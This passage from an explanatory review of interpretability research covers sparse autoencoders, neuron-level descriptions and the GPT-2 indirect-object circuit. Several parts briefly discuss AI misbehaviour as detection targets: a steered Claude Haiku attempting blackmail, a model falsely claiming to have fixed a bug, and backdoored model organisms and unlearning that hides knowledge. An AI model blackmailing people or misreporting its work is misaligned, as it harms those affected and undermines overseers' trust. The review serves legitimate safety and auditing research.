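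Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from the existence of such features. A model trained on many stories of betrayal should have a feature for betrayal, and a model can know about lies without telling them. A feature's activity on a relevant prompt is also ambiguous. Questions about Sonnet itself, such as "How do you feel?", activated a feature for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, but a model might use the same feature to explain that it is harmless. The steering experiments support causal claims only about interventions, which often set features far above any activation observed in normal use. The researchers also state that they have not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

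### Tests against ordinary probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, with some jailbreaks and tested them on different ones. They also included harmless tasks that contained harmful text, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC over 0.99 even on the new jailbreaks. Probes that used a single SAE feature did much worse. Probes that combined about 20 features did well on familiar jailbreaks but noticeably worse on new ones.

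The team had expected the opposite, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions lost information. A linear probe trained on them scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations on familiar jailbreaks, but 0.048 lower on new ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap between SAE probes and linear probes. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing several other negative results as well as its own.

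In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE probes improve on ordinary methods across 113 classification tasks, from identifying basketball players to judging grammar. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. Adding SAE probes to the five ordinary methods they could pick from slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also showed no overall advantage in conditions that should have favoured them, including very little training data, incorrect labels and unfamiliar inputs.

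A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" identified sentences containing that phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had worked across languages, but evidently not every feature with a clear label does.

Some earlier results in favour of SAEs also depended on weak comparisons. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use every token in a prompt, instead of only the last, the share of tasks on which they beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the ordinary probes could use every token too, the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared during the project once the team found a strong enough alternative.

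Probing may still be the wrong test of an SAE. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise much better. He thinks these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few meaningful concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs in particular. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks's argument explains why SAEs might not outperform other methods, but not why their reconstructions are missing information.

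### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features, which is evidence against the idea that SAEs discover the features the model really uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared.

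Many of the features not shared between runs were still interpretable, so a single run misses features that another would find. More runs reduced the proportion of unshared features only slowly. With nine dictionaries for a small model, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others.

These figures do not apply directly to Sonnet. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, like Anthropic's, were more consistent than TopK SAEs. However, larger dictionaries were less consistent than smaller ones, and Anthropic's were very large. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

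Artificial data allow a more direct test because researchers choose the true features in advance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but the result shows that explaining 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations is not evidence that the SAEs found the right features.

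### Missing features and reconstruction error

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it occurred in the training data. They estimate that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with around a billion working features, and their largest had about 12 million. They think they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet.

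A larger dictionary would capture more concepts, but it might not remove all of the reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Large SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as small ones. A linear map from the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, which suggests that the SAEs consistently missed certain directions. The rest, which the paper calls nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, when the number of active features was held fixed.

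Replacing a model's activations with reconstructions made its predictions worse, and this nonlinear part of the error contributed to the damage in proportion to its size. An SAE trained on the nonlinear part found features that were less interpretable than those found by one trained on the linear part. If the trend continues, bigger dictionaries of the same kind will always leave out some information that affects the model's output.

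Because of these gaps, an SAE cannot strongly support a claim that something is absent from a model. If no deception feature is active while a model answers a question, the model may be honest, but the dictionary may also lack a feature for this kind of deception, or have one that fails to respond, like the living-room feature in French. The model could also represent the concept through a combination of features with harmless labels. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Finally, the relevant information may be in the reconstruction error, which the features do not capture.

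Suppose there is a 60% chance that the dictionary contains the right feature, as with the boroughs, and that if it does, the feature responds to 80% of lies and never to honest answers. An investigator using the dictionary would then detect 48% of lies. If the investigator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an answer is a lie, finding no active feature lowers that chance only to about 5.5%. The 80% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for most safety-relevant features.

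### Discovering unknown concepts

One useful feature may be enough for discovery, even if the dictionary is incomplete. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this explains the mixed record of SAEs. In the negative results, researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, remove or steer towards. SAEs have done better when researchers were looking for unknown concepts.

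Their main example is earlier work by Movva and colleagues on which news headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe those features. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. In another study, the same approach showed that people comparing AI responses to produce training data often preferred toxic ones, which developers would want to know before using the data.

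Peng and colleagues point out that unreliable features do less harm in this role. Once researchers have used a feature to form a hypothesis, they can test it by labelling the texts for the concept directly, so it doesn't matter if the feature missed some cases.

The DeepMind team similarly noticed, while preparing its data, that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded without learning anything about harm. The team corrected the data, which also helped the linear probes, and these then outperformed the SAEs.

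However, simpler methods can also lead to such discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find that AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human ones often ended with a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. The evidence supports SAEs as a source of hypotheses, but their advantage over simpler methods depends on the task.

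### Predicting which features affect behaviour

A hypothesis about a model's behaviour also needs a causal test, and the usual feature labels are poor guides to which features to try. In a post for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, that both appeared to represent "green". Both were active when the researchers asked Claude for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

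To understand the difference, the researchers ranked the later features that each one influenced by the strength of the connection, adjusted for how often the connected features were active together. The feature that mattered was connected to features for colour names, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web pages use. The researchers therefore asked for the hexadecimal value of green, and found that suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

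They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group and scored the position of the correct one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
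| Those texts and the output tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than chance when it had only the texts that researchers normally use to label features. The groups were deliberately difficult, but an auditor who finds several features related to deception faces a similar choice. Downstream connections helped, though the researchers call the gain modest, and ten groups are too few to estimate it precisely.

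The researchers also applied the method to a blackmail scenario like the one in the audit of Sonnet 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to take part. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but most were connected to features for discussing desperation. Only one had connections that suggested acting on it, and it was the only one that made Haiku attempt blackmail when the researchers strengthened it. To show that this feature also causes blackmail in an unsteered model, they would need a case in which Haiku attempts blackmail without steering and stops when they suppress the feature.

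## Whether single neurons are already understandable

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that a network's own neurons were too muddled to study. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that this belief rested largely on misread evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote some of the early papers whose conclusions he now rejects. If he is right, researchers could study a model's own parts directly, without training a second network that loses information and learns partly different features each time.

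Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis. Researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic published more detailed measurements in November. Goodfire has a commercial interest in whether single neurons are already understandable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

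### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the small language model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started got similar results in GPT-2. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 tried to explain 307,000 neurons, and its short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them (1.7%).

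The best-known examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The network also had a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of neurons that detected dogs in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. They used this circuit to introduce the idea of superposition.

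### A second look at the vision examples

Cammarata now thinks he and his colleagues misread both cases. They had relied on feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts an artificial image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), the training images included so many cats and dogs that the algorithm tended to add fur and whiskers even when the neuron detected something more general. Cammarata's team constrained the algorithm to follow the way real images activate a neuron, and also looked at what suppressed each neuron most.

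With these changes, the "cat and car" neuron turned out to detect V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame and the spray from a fireboat. Round shapes suppressed it. The "dog" neurons detected symmetrical objects that face the camera, and the car signal passed through them to later circuits. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the supposedly hidden combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

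Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata attributes this to an architecture in which deep layers learned poorly. When he added later architectural improvements but kept the training data and model size the same, he found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small version, one neuron might respond to all cars, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

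In a more extreme test, 高 cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If superposition occurs when neurons run out, it should have occurred here. He reports that each neuron instead covered a broader but still coherent category, and that one of them replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. But this layer detects curves and similar shapes, which are present in almost every image. Superposition works only when few concepts occur together, so the theory predicts little of it in such a layer. The experiments across model sizes are better evidence because they include the deep layers.

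Earlier work on the same network seems to suggest the opposite. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that sparse autoencoders could split some of its polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. The result isn't conclusive, because an autoencoder could also split a genuine detector of V shapes into "cats" and "cars", and each part would look cleaner than the original neuron.

### Why positive and negative activations count separately

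In older language models such as GPT-2, each neuron computes one weighted sum of its inputs, and a nonlinear function turns negative results into almost zero. Many recent models use gated neurons instead. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the incoming vector *x* and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

Training sets the directions *g* and *u*. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first sum acts as a gate. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed vector *w* and adds the result to the residual stream.

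Suppose the gate sum is 4, which SiLU turns into 3.9. If the other sum is 3, the activation is about 12, and the neuron adds 12*w*. If the other sum is −3, the neuron subtracts 12*w*. When the gate sum is −4, the activation stays close to zero whether the other sum is 3 or −3.

A gated neuron can therefore respond strongly to two different kinds of input, with opposite effects on the residual stream. Cammarata calls the two signs of its activation the neuron's poles and assesses each separately. By the older way of counting, a neuron with one job at each pole would have two jobs, so his figures are more generous than earlier ones. But this difference in counting cannot explain the contrast with GPT-2, because GPT-2's neurons never have strongly negative activations.

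### What the 90% estimate covers

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The estimate depends on what counts as one job. A pole that responds strongly to Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and Cammarata counts these weaker responses as part of the same job. He attributes them to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends during training from its original concept to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

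Each step in that chain makes sense, but "iy" and "do it yourself" have so little in common that someone who knew only the first step would not predict the last. The idea may explain why a neuron responds to a mixture without making the neuron easier to use as a monitor, since a monitor for one end of the chain would still raise false alarms at the other. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how a researcher treats weak activations and what they count as one thing, and he advises against treating it as precise.

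The estimate also concerns only MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that superposition occurs in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons while residual-stream dictionaries, like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, still address a real problem.

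### Removing the weak activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the hypothesis on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. In each layer, the chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons. For each token, they kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero.

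The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.00, for example, this would raise it to 2.06 and lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to about 12.8%. Most of the neurons' influence therefore comes from their strongest activations, and researchers can concentrate on describing those.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons used it. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one dominant mode, though a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

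Grouping by connections makes the test depend less on a person's judgment of which texts are related. Two texts on different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron performs the same function in both.

### Predicting activity from a description

A description of a neuron is useful only if it predicts what the neuron will do. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them, then gave the descriptions to other models for three tests.

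| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, and use the predictions in place of the real ones | Repairs 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired |
| Write new text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than on any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

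The 95% figure is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. If the neuron is active in 1% of passages and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron is active, only about one in six of its predictions of activity will be correct. Using random text for comparison also makes the test easier. The description "the Titanic" is enough to distinguish passages about the ship from recipes, but distinguishing them from passages about another shipwreck would be harder.

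The simulation test is more demanding because it measures whether predicted activations can serve the same function as the real ones inside the model. A result of 73% means the descriptions capture most of what matters about a neuron's strong activations but still leave out a good deal. These errors could add up if researchers replaced thousands of neurons at once.

### What neurons add to the residual stream

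Most earlier descriptions of neurons covered only the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output. It uses the Jacobian lens to express in words the vector that each neuron adds.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, and in both cases it promotes the output "John". Its effect is the same even though it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. Its activations are always negative when its gate is open, so the relevant direction is −*w*, the negative of its output weight vector.

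A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This could be an underestimate, because the Jacobian lens shows only concepts that have their own token, so it might miss a second concept that doesn't. The figure also counts individual cases, so the same neuron could still add unrelated concepts in different contexts.

Another worry was that the same vector might mean different things at different depths. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so one description of a neuron's output can apply well beyond its own layer.

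Facts were spread across more neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. An auditor could probably read how the model recalls a fact, but switching off one neuron would usually not delete it.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Neurons could be useful for safety even if their descriptions are imperfect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons in open-weight models, based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the words they added. This requires no labelled examples, which probes need and which are hard to obtain for deception.

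The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. Sparse autoencoders also tend to do worse than ordinary probes when labels are available, but using neurons doesn't require training a dictionary first.

The researchers also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They used model organisms that had backdoors, broad misbehaviour from narrow training, or traits passed on from another model through seemingly unrelated data. In these cases, fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had already learned, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The method needs an earlier version of the model, so it cannot reveal flaws that version already had.

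Another experiment, by Shone and Dunlap, examined public models that had undergone unlearning, which is training to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resembled a backdoor. Someone who ran only a behavioural test would see low accuracy on questions about cyberattacks and might conclude that the knowledge was gone, an error that evidence from neurons can correct in this case.

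### The number of neurons grows with model size

Goodfire's sparsity result covers a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The table shows the four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

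| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every model family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number someone has to deal with to follow a computation still rose steeply.

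The original figure also excludes the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. According to inneratom-ai, counting its neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together would reduce the share to 12% for the same loss.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends, and those tokens may already be similar. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead of the router. The researchers have not yet tested this on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token it is.

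These results are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, since a larger model may use more of these neurons at a time. Some questions can also be answered without examining every neuron in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. Open-ended behaviour is harder to study because researchers do not know in advance which few neurons matter.

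### From single neurons to complex behaviour

At the rate in the table, about 143 million neuron activations contribute to a 500-token answer from the largest Gemma 3 model. A correct label for each would not show why the model gave that answer. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

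Labels for single neurons may also not be enough to predict what happens when neurons act together. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector, but the effect of the sum may not match the list of concepts in the labels. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that made a model perform four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated one. Hewitt optimised these vectors to have such effects, and the vectors that neurons add may combine more simply. A researcher would still have to test the combination as well as its parts.

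Goodfire's analysis of modes partly answers this objection because it describes neurons by their connections to one another. But a neuron's immediate connections are only a small part of a complex behaviour. In *David Africa's Shortform*, Africa (2026) considers it highly speculative that understanding neurons could be most of what interpretability needs.

### Inputs that the descriptions have not covered

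A neuron's description is based on texts that somebody has examined. testingthewaters asks whether Goodfire's results would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, unusual tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These inputs matter because safety researchers want to anticipate failures in unfamiliar situations.

Even a very large corpus can miss a rare trigger. If a phrase occurs once in 100 billion tokens on average, a random sample of 10 billion tokens has about a 90% chance of not containing it. A harmless-sounding description of a neuron could be correct for the whole sample and still be wrong when the phrase appears.

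The writing test is a partial reply, since agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in such a corpus. This shows that descriptions can be used to predict new activating inputs that fit them, but it doesn't rule out a strong response to an input that doesn't fit. Comparing models before and after fine-tuning is more promising for rare triggers, because Shone and Dunlap developed auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights.

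### A complete list of neurons as safety evidence

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its descriptions score similarly to a human expert's on automated measures. The description of this model's "John" neuron does not mention John. A list of descriptions for safety work would have to include what each neuron adds to the residual stream, as well as what activates it.

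With a list like that, an auditor could search a model for neurons related to cyberattacks or evaluation awareness, then ablate them to test whether they affect a particular behaviour. Engineers could monitor the same neurons after release or check how further training changes them. The list would also be a good starting point for presence and cause claims, because it would include concepts that researchers might never have thought to train a probe for.

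A list of accurate descriptions for every neuron would not show that a model is honest. A neuron that represents lying may be active when the model reads a crime novel, and a model can lie without using such a neuron. For example, it might falsely claim to have fixed a bug using only neurons that represent bugs, repairs and finished work, all of which would have accurate and harmless descriptions. The list would also omit the attention heads, which determine what information reaches each neuron.

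The list would also be incomplete at the accuracy Cammarata reports. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4% of the poles are not understood, that leaves about 65,000 to 130,000 unexplained, and the grammar result suggests that 100 neurons can be enough to control a behaviour.

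## The circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name

Circuit analysis studies how a model's parts, including attention heads as well as neurons, together produce one behaviour. The best-studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...".

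The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. Since e^3.56 is about 35, the right name was typically about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The logit difference ignores all other words, and the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, presumably because words such as "the" could also come next.

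### From the repeated name to the answer

The circuit has three main steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") act at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John" and bring the signal to the end of the sentence.
3. Name-mover heads also act at "to", and copy whichever name they attend to into the output. The signal steers their attention away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

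Another group, the induction heads, detects the repetition in a different way. Earlier heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went" because it followed an earlier "John". The circuit also includes two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The whole circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

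### How patching located the heads

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the answer. Ordinary activation patching is too blunt for this, because changing one head's output also changes every later head that reads it. They therefore developed path patching, which measures a head's direct effect on a chosen target:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Record every head's output.
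2. Run the original sentence again, but give the head under study its output from the three-name version. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs, and record what the target receives.
3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the target's input to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

If the logit difference falls, the path from the head to the target carried information that helps the model choose "Mary". When the target was the final output, three heads in the last layers, called the name movers, caused large drops. The researchers then targeted the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend, and found four S-inhibition heads. Repeating the process on the S-inhibition heads led to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

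They also used patching to find out what the S-inhibition heads transmit. These heads might identify the repeated name by the name itself or by its position. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name as the original but reverses the position signal. The researchers patched the heads' outputs from altered sentences like this one into the original and measured the logit difference.

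| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone makes "John" the more likely completion, whereas reversing the name signal alone does not. The heads therefore mainly pass on a position in the sentence rather than the name itself. This is a much more specific finding than that the heads matter.

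The analysis did not cover the MLPs in the same detail. Removing the first MLP did harm the model's performance. Removing any other one usually did little harm, but removing all the others together made the model fail. The circuit explains how the model moves information between words better than how it processes that information at each word.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. In each test, they ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over three-name sentences built from the same template. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. Below, F is the average logit difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated.

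Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's score of 3.56.

Completeness requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. Suppose that a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one of them. A circuit containing just one would be faithful, but removing it would leave the circuit with nothing while the model still worked. The test therefore removes the same set of heads K from both and checks that

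|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

stays small for every K within the circuit. It did for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. The circuit failed this test, and the sets that exposed the failure mixed heads from several classes in ways nobody could easily interpret.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute something. A redundant head may seem useless while its substitutes are present, so the test first removes other heads. For example, with two of the three duplicate-token heads gone, removing the third lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.05 to 0.60. Every head passed, although some changed the score by only about 1% of the model's original logit difference.

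When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the right name. They picked out eight of these heads and called them backup name movers. They suspect the cause is dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours networks that have substitutes for those parts. This kind of compensation is called the hydra effect. An engineer who removed the main heads behind a harmful behaviour might likewise find that the behaviour continued.

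A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But it was less complete, so selecting a circuit by faithfulness score alone would have led to a worse explanation.

### Sentences that repeat both names

If the model detects repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should make errors more likely. When Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a third "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. The researchers therefore used their explanation to predict a weakness on new inputs, though they admit that someone could have found it without the circuit.

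The model still preferred the right name in most of these cases, even though the simple procedure would have discarded both names. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on similar sentences of their own and got a stranger result.

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
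|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain, and Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The original circuit includes a path into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John", because "Mary" never occurred twice in the sentences used to find the circuit. When researchers test the circuit, they replace everything outside that path with averages, including the signal that "Mary" is repeated. The circuit can then detect only the repetition of "John", so it correctly chooses "Mary".

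The heads themselves generalised better than this suggests. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original heads, with some added connections.

### How ablation and prompts change the result

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed that the 87% also depends on seemingly minor choices in how the circuit is tested. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating with activations from a single three-name sentence, rather than with averages, lowered the scores.

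The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before the percentage is calculated. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit. Scores varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

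Some of these choices change the task the circuit must perform. Setting activations to zero removes information that is the same in every test sentence, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. A circuit tested this way must therefore include the mechanism that determines that the next word is a name. Replacing activations with averages preserves that information, so the circuit doesn't need the mechanism. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, and that there is no single best circuit for a set of prompts until researchers specify how they will test it.

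The problem also appears in larger models. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding circuits automatically, reports circuits for twelve combinations of models and tasks. All of them recovered at least 91% of the model's performance when patching supplied the missing activations. When zeros were used instead, scores on the name task ranged from 0.24 for Google's Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 for Microsoft's Phi-2, a gap that the patching test did not show.

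Different prompts can produce different circuits too. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed clusters according to whether the giver or the receiver was named first, and heads in different clusters received different signals. Averaging over both orders can hide these differences. Some of the variation comes from the search method rather than the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a more consistent version of a popular automatic method, which had given noticeably different circuits for different samples of the same kind of prompt.

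### Several circuits that pass the same tests

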